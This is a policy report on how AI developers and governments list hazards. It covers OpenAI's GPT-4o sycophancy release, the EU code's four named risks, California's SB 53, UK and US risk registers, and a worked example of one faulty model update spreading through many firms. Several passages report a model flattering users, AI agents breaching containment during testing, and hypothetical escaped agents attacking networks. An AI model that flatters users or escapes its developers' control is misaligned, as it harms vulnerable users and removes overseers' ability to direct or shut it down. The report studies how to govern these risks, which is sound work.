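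The reply is right about giving testers a veto. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers object.) Out of 100 updates, a veto would stop eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones, or more than three sound updates for every faulty one.

But an objection can delay a release for a closer look without cancelling it. In the same example, 35 updates would each wait a few days while someone asked the testers what felt off and ran a test for it. In April, OpenAI recognised the problem after only two days of public use, though it had far more users to learn from than any trial would. Sharma and colleagues' questions were already available, and three months later the company had its own test, on which GPT-4o scored nearly three times as badly as GPT-5.

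Waiting would also have meant only a short delay to some improvements, because OpenAI could have left the previous version of GPT-4o running while it investigated. TEPCO's plant, by contrast, stayed exposed to tsunamis while the company asked for more study.

Expert judgement is noisy even when a company collects it carefully. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI still used clinicians' judgements to develop its tests, because that much disagreement is tolerable with written definitions and enough raters. In April 2025, its testers had no definition of sycophancy and no score to record for it, so they conveyed their doubts to those deciding on the launch as a feeling about tone.

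## AI risks named in law in the European Union and the United States

OpenAI could stop tracking persuasion, and release an update without testing it for sycophancy, because it had written its own rules. Since 2025, governments have begun naming some of the risks themselves. An EU code names four, and every developer that signs its safety chapter must assess all of them for its most advanced models. California law defines "catastrophic risk", and large developers must use that definition. Both make it harder for a company to drop a hazard they cover, but some of the hazards in earlier sections are covered by neither.

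### The four risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess.

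| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or powerful decision-makers |

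A signatory can't justify leaving out one of these risks by saying that it seems unlikely or that the evidence is thin. It must estimate the risk's probability and severity, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The chapter also gives a working definition of loss of control. A UK minister who was asked for a definition in Parliament didn't give one.

For each of the four risks, signatories to the code must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They therefore have to find a measure even for a risk that nobody can measure well, which OpenAI's 2025 criteria would leave untracked.

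OpenAI doesn't appear to have done this for manipulation, which has no tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework. Signatories must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so that copy may contain tiers the public can't see. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to fall short of the code.

### How a fifth risk gets in

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include the concentration of power and harm to public mental health, democratic processes and privacy. Signatories then gather evidence, including reports of serious incidents and near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has published, and use it to decide which of the candidate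 risks are systemic.

Under the EU's code of practice, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread widely through the products people build on the model. The second characteristic is broad, because the impact can come from foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Speed and irreversibility can also help qualify a risk as systemic, but the code doesn't require either, whereas OpenAI's framework requires harm to be either immediate or beyond repair.

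The developer decides whether a risk meets these tests, and sycophancy shows how much discretion that leaves. Sycophancy can harm public mental health, and it can spread to every product that uses a flattering model, so it probably has the last two characteristics. But small, old models flatter people too, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. Another developer could reply that only a very capable model is good enough company for people to come to depend on it. I find the second argument more convincing.

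Developers also have a reason not to add a risk. Once a developer calls a risk systemic, it has to write scenarios for it, test for it, set acceptance criteria and justify the result to the AI Office. The staff of Japan's disaster council faced a similar incentive, because listing an earthquake created a legal duty to plan for it. The code makes this work slightly easier by letting developers use other criteria for an unlisted risk if measurable levels don't suit it.

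A lack of data is less of an obstacle under the code than in the UK's method, which can exclude a risk for that reason. The code's preamble applies the precautionary principle to risks that nobody can yet assess fully, and says developers should consider where current trends in AI are heading.

Before releasing a model, the developer must describe to the AI Office how it searched for risks and justify its account of the risks it found. The code doesn't expressly require the developer to list the risks it considered and rejected, so even a careful description could leave them out. Developers must record how and why they changed their framework. British officials left no such record when they removed the aviation entry in 2009.

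### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta had declined to sign by August 2025. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are any of the large Chinese developers.

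Companies have a good reason to sign the code, because regulators will presume that a developer following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Act's general definition of systemic risk still applies to them, but they haven't committed to covering the four named risks. Meta's own framework covered only cyber attacks and weapons, so signing would have changed more for Meta than for most developers.

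The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

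Some of the requests concern the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The scientific panel of independent experts, appointed in June, contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed since.

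It isn't clear that the law covers these incidents, because they happened during testing or development. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to testing. The code's drafters evidently intended broader coverage, since they asked developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU may be unable to act on the best evidence so far of loss of control, even though it lists that risk.

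The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that campaigners and researchers wrote in November. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to move from asking questions to issuing fines and taking models off the market.

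### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a much narrower definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

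- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The table applies these conditions to several hazards, most of them from earlier sections.

| Hazard | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
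|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a terrorist release a pathogen | Plausibly | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct a model in an attack on a power grid | Plausibly | Yes | No |
| AI agents escape a test and attack a hospital network | Plausibly | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use a model in thousands of small frauds | In total, perhaps | No | No |
| A sycophantic model worsens many users' mental illness | In total, perhaps | No | No |
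| Political propaganda from a model swings an election | Only indirectly | Doubtful | No |

The attack on the power grid is the most surprising exclusion. The legislature mentioned AI-enabled hacking among its reasons for passing the law, but the law's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU code covers cyberattacks with or without that oversight.

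The single-incident rule excludes harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to 100 deaths a year, an invented figure. That is about twice the threshold, but each death would probably be a separate incident. If an escaped model caused a building fire that killed 51 people, that single incident would exceed the threshold.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered some of these cases. It set the threshold at more than 100 people but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A fraud campaign would easily count as a scheme, and releasing a flattering model to millions of people might be a course of conduct. A later analysis by the California State Assembly gives a threshold of 50 people and includes only the words "single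 incident". The change extended the law to smaller sudden disasters but weakened its coverage of gradual harm.

A fair argument for this is that a developer can investigate one incident and work out what its model contributed, but it's much harder to show that a chatbot caused a small increase in deaths across a population. Lawsuits may also be a better way to deal with individual injuries. But a developer sued over one death has to explain only that case, while a risk assessment would require it to look for a wider pattern of harm before release.

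### The duties, and New York's version

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of the risks from using models inside the company.

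A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule would be useful against silent removals of risks, but the law defines a framework as the developer's measures against catastrophic risk. A company that dropped persuasion today could argue that it owed no explanation because persuasion is outside that definition.

The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident qualifies only if someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, or the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk. Escaping control is not enough by itself. If an agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the break-in might therefore go unreported, even though it would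 be useful evidence about a much worse escape.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As a bill, it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and an unlikely disaster could easily fail that test. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The more important remaining difference may be that New York gives its financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could add detail without passing another law.

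### How RAND assessed AI

The US Congress gave the job of assessing AI to officials instead of developers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back human civilisation. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs, did the analysis. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes (Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*).

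The likelihood of some of these risks is much easier to estimate than that of others. Geologists can date past super-eruptions and astronomers can count asteroids, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Willis and colleagues still assessed AI alongside the other risks. They considered the kinds of disaster it could contribute to: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the breakdown of social, economic and other critical systems, and the disempowerment of humanity. They then discussed the uncertainty and timing of the risk separately.

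This is a reasonable way to keep a hazard on a list when nobody has a good estimate of its probability. An official who reads that AI could contribute to a pandemic can ask whether laboratories screen their orders, whatever the probability is. But two of the five routes lead to hazards that have their own entries, so someone who added up the entries could count the same pandemic twice, or the people responsible for each entry could assume that the others had dealt with it.

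Human disempowerment, though, has no other obvious place among the six. UK officials mostly treat AI as something that makes other risks worse. If the RAND team had treated AI only that way, it would have missed disempowerment.

### Does a fixed list help?

The best evidence for fixed lists of risks comes from OpenAI. Three months after the company stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear weapons, the EU code listed both, and OpenAI signed it. By May 2026, one of the company's published frameworks included manipulation again, along with California's much lower threshold for harm. OpenAI might have made these changes anyway, but the law is the most likely explanation because the company wrote that framework mainly to comply with it.

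Listing manipulation in law could get the risk back into a framework, but it hasn't yet produced a public threshold for manipulation.

A fixed list can also become outdated. Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and two kinds of frontier developer, which determine the companies it covers, and recommend changes. Nobody has a similar duty to check whether the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the right hazards.

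The EU's list is easier to extend in practice, because developers have to consider what the scientific panel publishes. This gives an academic with a worrying paper a way to get a risk considered without persuading a government department, which they would have to do in the UK. However, the panel's first areas of work are mostly the four named risks, plus evaluation methods and "socio-technical risks", which it has paired with manipulation. Concentrating on risks already named is sensible for a new panel with limited time, but British planners came to prepare mainly for influenza in the same way.

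The laws name few risks compared with the number that worry specialists. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of these each have at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. They expected the worst harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

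I wouldn't take the percentages literally. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. They are certainly not independent, and much depends on what the experts counted as catastrophic. The ranking is still informative. California's definition doesn't name competition, centralised power or false information. The EU code includes false content and concentration of power among its examples, and manipulation overlaps with false content. Competition between developers fits poorly under both laws, because each developer assesses its own models and a race between companies isn't a property of any one model.

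Developers sometimes go beyond the risks named in law. OpenAI's published safety reports include tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies, none of which is among the EU's four risks or California's three kinds of conduct. However, the company hasn't published a minimum score for any of these tests.

The EU's approach, a short compulsory list with a duty to search for other risks, seems better than a closed list or letting each company choose. The list stops developers from dropping hazards that are inconvenient to them, and the duty at least makes them look for others. But the duty's effectiveness depends on how well the AI Office can check the results, and an office with 36 evaluators will probably spend most of its time on the four listed risks.

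## How a lab or a government can keep foreseen hazards in view

An organisation can't list every hazard, but it can ensure that a foreseen hazard is dropped only when someone decides to drop it. Governments and companies already use versions of most of the seven steps below, though rarely all together.

| Step | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect hazards from outside lists | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Staff time to sift the lists |
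| 2. Record every rejection in a log | Persuasion at OpenAI | A written record that lawyers can use |
| 3. Score uncertainty apart from likelihood | Coronavirus | A more complicated register |
| 4. Give unowned hazards a default owner | Blowouts on rigs BP leased | Work outside the owner's expertise |
| 5. Set a deadline and a provisional measure when asking for more evidence | The tsunami at Fukushima | Some precautions that prove unnecessary |
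| 6. Require independent sign-off for removals | Volcanic ash | Slower reviews |
| 7. Plan for consequences that several hazards share | Influenza plans that didn't suit Covid-19 | Less detail about any one hazard |

### Finding hazards and logging the rejections

The easiest way to find missing hazards is to check lists that others have already compiled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports MIT's survey of AI experts, uses a list that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 domains. A lab could compare its own framework with the 24 definitions in an afternoon.

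Governments can also consult more widely about risks. Norway consults every sector at every level about its risk assessment, according to Hilton. Britain has done much less of this. Among the witnesses to the House of Lords committee on risk planning, only a hospitality trade association had discussed risk with central government. A witness from the supply-chain industry hadn't known that the risk register existed. Roger Hargreaves, who ran Britain's assessment, worried about consulting too widely and said, "We cannot just open the floodgates". Officials could keep the number of suggestions manageable by asking trade bodies and universities for them and accepting only hazards that a specialist has already described in a document.

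Most suggested hazards won't make the register. A rejected-hazard log records each of these with the reason, the name of whoever decided, and a date for reconsidering it. The UK came close to this in 2013, when the Cabinet Office's public register gave three examples of hazards it had considered and excluded: asteroid strikes on populated areas, significant earthquakes in the UK, and plant diseases that seriously affect human welfare. The Cabinet Office promised to reconsider excluded risks every year, but it didn't publish the full list. It said only that the three examples had missed either the likelihood or the impact criteria, so an expert who disagreed couldn't tell which judgment to challenge.

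The promised annual reviews evidently didn't get many hazards listed early. Jennifer Cole of RUSI, a defence think tank, looked at the four new categories in the two latest editions of the register. Officials had added three of them (volcanic eruptions, public disorder and wildfires) only after serious disruption, and one, severe space weather, in advance. Cole wrote that many risks "bubble under" on the reserve lists until they happen, and that many of the people who need to plan for them don't always see the classified assessments that contain those lists. The count is slightly harsh, because it treats two volcanic risks as one category, and one of those, the gas-rich kind of eruption, had last happened on that scale in 1783–84.

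A log should name an event that would reopen the question, as well as a date. For wildfires, that event might have been the first fire to close roads and schools near a town. In February 2026, a minister used the phrase "kept under review" in reply to a question about AI loss of control, recorded by Parallel Parliament. That phrase does not commit anyone to revisit the issue on a particular date or after a particular event.

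Keeping a log of rejected hazards takes little staff time. If officials spent half a day a year on each of 40 hazards, the work would take one person about four weeks. The legal risk could be a much bigger problem. TEPCO's tsunami calculation became central evidence in lawsuits against its executives, and a lab that logs a hazard and rejects it creates a dated record that it knew about the hazard. Company lawyers will probably advise against keeping such a log. The best answer is for regulators to require the log from every large developer and keep the sensitive parts confidential, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

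### Scoring what nobody knows

A 1% estimate based on a century of records gets the same likelihood score as a 1% guess. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), which the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned, proposed a remedy. As Hilton describes it, officials would publish a numerical probability for each risk alongside a score for the quality of the evidence. Nine years later, Hilton was still urging the government to adopt this.

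The government now gives its scores confidence ratings, which serve much the same purpose. But a rating does little unless it changes how assessors treat the hazard. Officials recorded that they had low confidence in their low 2016 estimate for new diseases, but they kept it. When a hazard has a poor evidence score, I would require assessors to report the whole range of estimates and bar them from excluding the hazard for being unlikely.

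Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, sorted risks into six classes by how an organisation should manage them, and named the classes after figures from Greek mythology. He used nine indicators to sort them, including whether the harm is reversible, how long it takes to appear and whether it falls unfairly on some people. The examples below come from the House of Lords report.

| Class | What assessors know | Example |
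|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low likelihood, high impact | Nuclear power |
| Cyclops | High impact, uncertain likelihood | Floods and earthquakes |
| Pythia | Both highly uncertain | Human interference with ecosystems |
| Pandora | Both uncertain, with lasting and widespread damage | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | Both high and fairly well known, but the damage comes late | Climate change |
| Medusa | Both low, but the public is worried | Mobile phones |

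The classes include hazards of unknown likelihood, so an official who can't put a number on AI loss of control could file it under Pythia instead of leaving it out. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the system, which shows it is practical, though the committee cited no evidence that it helps those countries catch more hazards. The classes don't rank hazards, so a government that has to divide a budget still needs scores.

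Another method replaces likelihood with vulnerability. An impact-vulnerability matrix plots how much harm a hazard would do against how poorly prepared the country or company is for it. Hilton reports that private companies are moving towards this approach, and points out that it avoids arguments about time horizons, because a hospital without a backup generator is just as unprepared for a power cut whether the assessment covers two years or fifteen.

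Vulnerability is often easier to measure than likelihood. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the House of Lords committee that when his team modelled electricity failures in the UK, other infrastructure also failed in 40% of cases. About 15% of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. A government can use this kind of analysis to identify which substations need flood walls without knowing when the next flood will come.

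Used alone, though, the method would rank an asteroid strike near the top, because no country is ready for one. The committee was therefore right to want both matrices.

### Owners, deadlines and removals

If no department or team claims a hazard within, say, a month, it should go to a default owner. In many companies this could be the chief risk officer, a senior executive who oversees how every part of the business handles its risks. Business units still own their risks, and auditors check the whole arrangement. Hilton wanted the UK government to have an independent chief risk officer too, and wanted the central team to be able to challenge departments, which may overstate or understate a risk to change its priority.

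Default ownership matters particularly for AI. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered both general-purpose AI developers and governments highly responsible for almost every risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared by many can become "responsibility held by none". Developers and governments could back each other up, or each could wait for the other to act.

The drawback is that a central team will own hazards it doesn't understand. It can borrow experts, but it shouldn't keep a hazard for long, because departments know their sectors better and will be less inclined to take part if someone else is already doing the work.

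When the owner asks for more evidence, the request should come with a deadline and a provisional measure. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the House of Lords committee that continuous review is useful but that without a regular deadline it "does not force action". At the deadline, the organisation decides using the evidence it has. If the study isn't finished, the hazard goes on the register until it is, so delay no longer benefits anyone who would prefer to leave the hazard off.

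The provisional measure should be useful whichever way the evidence turns out. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, a flood plan that allows for different rates of sea-level rise, so its planners could start without settling on one. An AI lab that has no test for a suspected fault could limit a release to a small group of users while it builds the test. Some of these precautions will turn out to be a waste of money, so they should be cheap and easy to reverse.

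Removing a hazard from the register should require the written agreement of someone outside the team that maintains it. The closest precedent is in Switzerland, where, according to Hilton, the government sends its risk assessment to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a multidisciplinary research centre, for an independent second opinion. The institute reviews the assessment but can't veto it, and Hilton doesn't report what the institute has changed. The reviewer of a secret assessment would also need security clearance.

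The rule needn't slow anyone down much, because removals seem to be rare. The UK register grew from 89 risks in 2025 to 95 in 2026, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). The change consisted of seven additions and one removal, Russian gas. An outside reviewer could have approved that removal in an hour, because Britain had reduced its dependence on the gas, as Defence Online reported. Merging one hazard into another should also count as a removal, or officials could get round the rule by merging hazards instead of removing them.

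### Plans that cover more than one hazard

Some hazards will still be left off the register, and the last step limits the damage they do. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how people communicate risk, suggested to the House of Lords committee that planners work backwards from consequences, because very different events often have similar ones. Officials already base the UK's general plans on the largest plausible scale and duration of each shared consequence. The UK government also keeps stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in any emergency.

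Planning for consequences that several risks share seems the method most likely to work for hazards that nobody listed, but planners have to tell people about those consequences. In 2021 Hilton noted that the classified assessment listed food shortages as a consequence of several risks, while the public register left out common consequences. A supermarket using the public register might have prepared for a flood and a strike without realising that both could cause food shortages.

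One consequence an AI lab can prepare for is having to withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o after the sycophancy episode. A lab that practises withdrawing models would also be better prepared for a security hole or a dangerous capability, whether or not anybody had predicted it.

### A worked example: one model, many firms

Suppose thousands of companies run AI agents built on the same model. The developer releases an update with a fault that testing missed, and for three days all the agents make the same mistakes. They reject valid invoices, cancel deliveries and double-book hospital appointments.

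Specialists have described hazards like this invented one. One of the 24 domains in the expert survey is multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) discusses harms that nobody can trace to a single agent. It also breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, which is a good way to start an entry. Here the hazard is dependence on one model, the event is the faulty update, and the consequence is three days of wrong decisions.

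This case justifies a separate scenario, even if the register already has an entry for digital resilience failure, because it requires a different response. Engineers can end an ordinary outage by restoring the old software, but here somebody also has to find and reverse three days of bad payments and orders.

Three experts estimate the chance of this happening within five years at 0.1%, 0.8% and 10%. The table combines their answers in several ways and uses the likelihood bands from the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*.

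| Method | Likelihood | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.1% | 1 |
| Middle estimate | 0.8% | 2 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three, take the cube root) | 0.9% | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean (add the three, divide by three) | 3.6% | 3 |
| Highest estimate | 10% | 4 |

An official can therefore move the hazard up or down a band just by choosing which average to use. The arithmetic mean is the better default when the experts hold different theories and nobody knows whose is right. The geometric mean makes more sense when they are all estimating the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

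Both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean can give one expert a lot of influence. The most worried expert accounts for 92% of the arithmetic mean. But if a fourth expert estimated 0.001%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.17%, in band 1, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 2.7% and stay in band 3. The organisation should choose its formula before it sees any estimates, and print the estimates next to the result.

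It should also ask the experts why they disagree. In this example, the most worried expert might be assuming that developers update every customer at once, and the least worried that they do it gradually. Asking the developers could settle that. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a 2020 review of how researchers estimate existential hazards, recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It also warns that people often quote badly made estimates when better ones exist.

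The experts' disagreement doesn't affect whether to list the hazard, because even the lowest estimate, about 1 in 5,000 a year, is 20 times the UK's old cut-off. It may not affect the decision on the provisional measure either. Suppose the failure would cost £5 billion, and developers could halve that by keeping the previous version of a model available for 30 days after each update. If this costs £15 million over five years, it pays for itself at any five-year likelihood above 0.6%. Two of the three experts' estimates are above that, so officials can go ahead without agreeing on an average. If it cost £50 million, the break-even likelihood would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which formula officials used to average the estimates.

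The finished entry might look like this, with all the figures invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Band 3: 3.6%, from estimates of 0.1%, 0.8% and 10% |
| Quality of evidence | Poor: three judgements and no precedent on this scale |
| Impact | 4: £5 billion in losses and 20 deaths |
| Vulnerability | High: of 100 large firms, 70 use the model and only 20 of those could switch within a day |
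| Renn's class | Cyclops |
| Owner | The Cabinet Office, until a department takes over |
| Deadline | Six months, for a study of how developers release updates |
| Provisional measure | Developers keep the previous version available for 30 days |
| Shared plan | Manual payments and hospital bookings, as for a cyber attack |
| Removal | Only with an outside reviewer's written agreement |

The vulnerability figure is probably the most useful one in the entry. Obtaining it would require a survey rather than a forecast, and the owner can see from it that 50 firms need a backup.

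### Checking a register against the expert survey

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts estimated severity only for domains they knew about, so each domain was assessed by between 34 and 163 people. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective safety measures.

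An organisation can check its register by recording where it deals with each of the 24 domains: in a scored entry, on another list, within a broader entry, in the rejection log, or nowhere. It then needs to decide what to do about any domain it deals with nowhere. This table applies the check to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for the five domains that the experts judged most severe. The percentages are the average estimates that Saeri and colleagues report for catastrophic harm if nothing changes.

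| Domain | Chance of catastrophe | Place in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Partly tracked; persuasion left out |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Mostly tracked; nuclear weapons only a research category |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | No category |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | No category |
| False information | 12.8% | No category |

Some of these gaps are defensible. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on models can't fix the way AI concentrates power, and that the problem is more a matter for competition policy and labour protections than for developers' safety teams. OpenAI could record that reasoning in a log and name the regulator it thinks should act. The same argument is weaker for competitive dynamics, because a lab that races its rivals helps cause the problem.

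A lab shouldn't check only the domains at the top of the severity ranking. The top ten, for example, leave out overreliance and unsafe use, which covers emotional dependence on AI and is the domain closest to sycophancy. It came 20th for severity, but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to pick the three domains that most concerned them.

The survey also contains a good example of how to leave a risk out. The experts rated the welfare of AI systems, but the scale measured harm to people and institutions, and many struggled to apply it. Saeri and colleagues left the domain out of their charts, explained why, published the data separately and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant.

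The percentages are much less reliable than the list. The researchers tracked their invitations to 826 experts, of whom 20% completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% in the scenario with safety measures, but the experts may have had different measures in mind.

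No one can copy the survey's percentages into the UK's matrix, because the two use different thresholds for severity. A catastrophe in the survey means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the UK's top band starts just above 1,000 deaths.

### The case for a short register

Following all seven steps would produce many entries, and some experienced people think registers are already too long. The public UK register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 95 in 2026, counting linked scenarios. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the House of Lords committee that even the 38-risk version was not "much guide to prioritising resources". Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, doubted that trying to be comprehensive was productive, because nobody can anticipate everything. He wanted a short document with the main risks, plans to make the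 country more resilient to them, and a flexible way to respond to surprises. David Blagden, a security scholar, thought lists grow because "we do not want to be proven wrong".

There is some evidence that long public registers don't guide their readers. The 2026 register rates a pandemic among the most severe risks facing the UK. But BCI, a professional body for people who prepare organisations for disruption, found that only 3.4% of practitioners named pandemics or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years. Just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers when they look for new threats. Adding another risk to the 95 already on the register won't fix this, and shortening it might not either.

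Some of the growth may reflect greater openness. In 2013 the Cabinet Office published fewer than 30 categories, but officials were already working with a classified list of about 80.

I agree with Ricketts that ministers should read a short list. Nobody can give serious attention to 95 priorities, and ten or fifteen would be plenty. But officials can keep a longer register beneath that list, and a log of rejected hazards beneath the register. The UK has begun to build such layers, for example with the UKHSA assessment of health risks. Letwin's argument also applies mainly to surprises. It supports building general capabilities, but it is a weak reason to discard hazards that specialists have already described.

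Hazards in the lower layers can be forgotten, as Cole saw with the reserve lists. It would help to have a rule that if a hazard's review date passes without a decision, the hazard goes onto the ministers' list until somebody makes one. This would give officials a strong incentive to keep the log up to date.

### Hindsight

The cases in this report make leaving hazards off a register look worse than it usually is. Most of them concern hazards that later caused harm, because those are what inquiries, courts and journalists investigate. In 2013, for example, British officials excluded asteroid strikes and devastating earthquakes. Britain has had neither since, and few people remember the exclusions.

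Even a sensible selection would produce some embarrassing omissions, because some of the hazards left out would happen and somebody would then find the papers that had predicted them. If 40 hazards on a reserve list each had a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, about two of them would happen within a decade.

Cole's count needs the same caution. New entries follow events partly because events are good evidence, and officials who add wildfires after a bad one are learning from it. Listing a hazard in advance also earns little credit if the hazard never occurs. Three late additions out of four is a poor record for an early-warning system, but nobody knows how many a good system would make.

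No one seems to have compared organisations that follow these seven steps with similar ones that don't. Outside ratings are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Hilton points out that the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, months before Covid-19.

Hilton suggests that the government publish numerical estimates and then check them against what happens, as the Office for Budget Responsibility does with its economic forecasts. The register's likelihood bands already make this possible. If 20 entries each have a likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years, between one and five of them should happen in that time, on average.

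A log of rejected hazards would allow the same check on them. Suppose officials reject 40 hazards because they estimate that each has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. If they are right, the chance that any of the 40 happens in the next ten years is at most 0.4%, so a single occurrence would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low.
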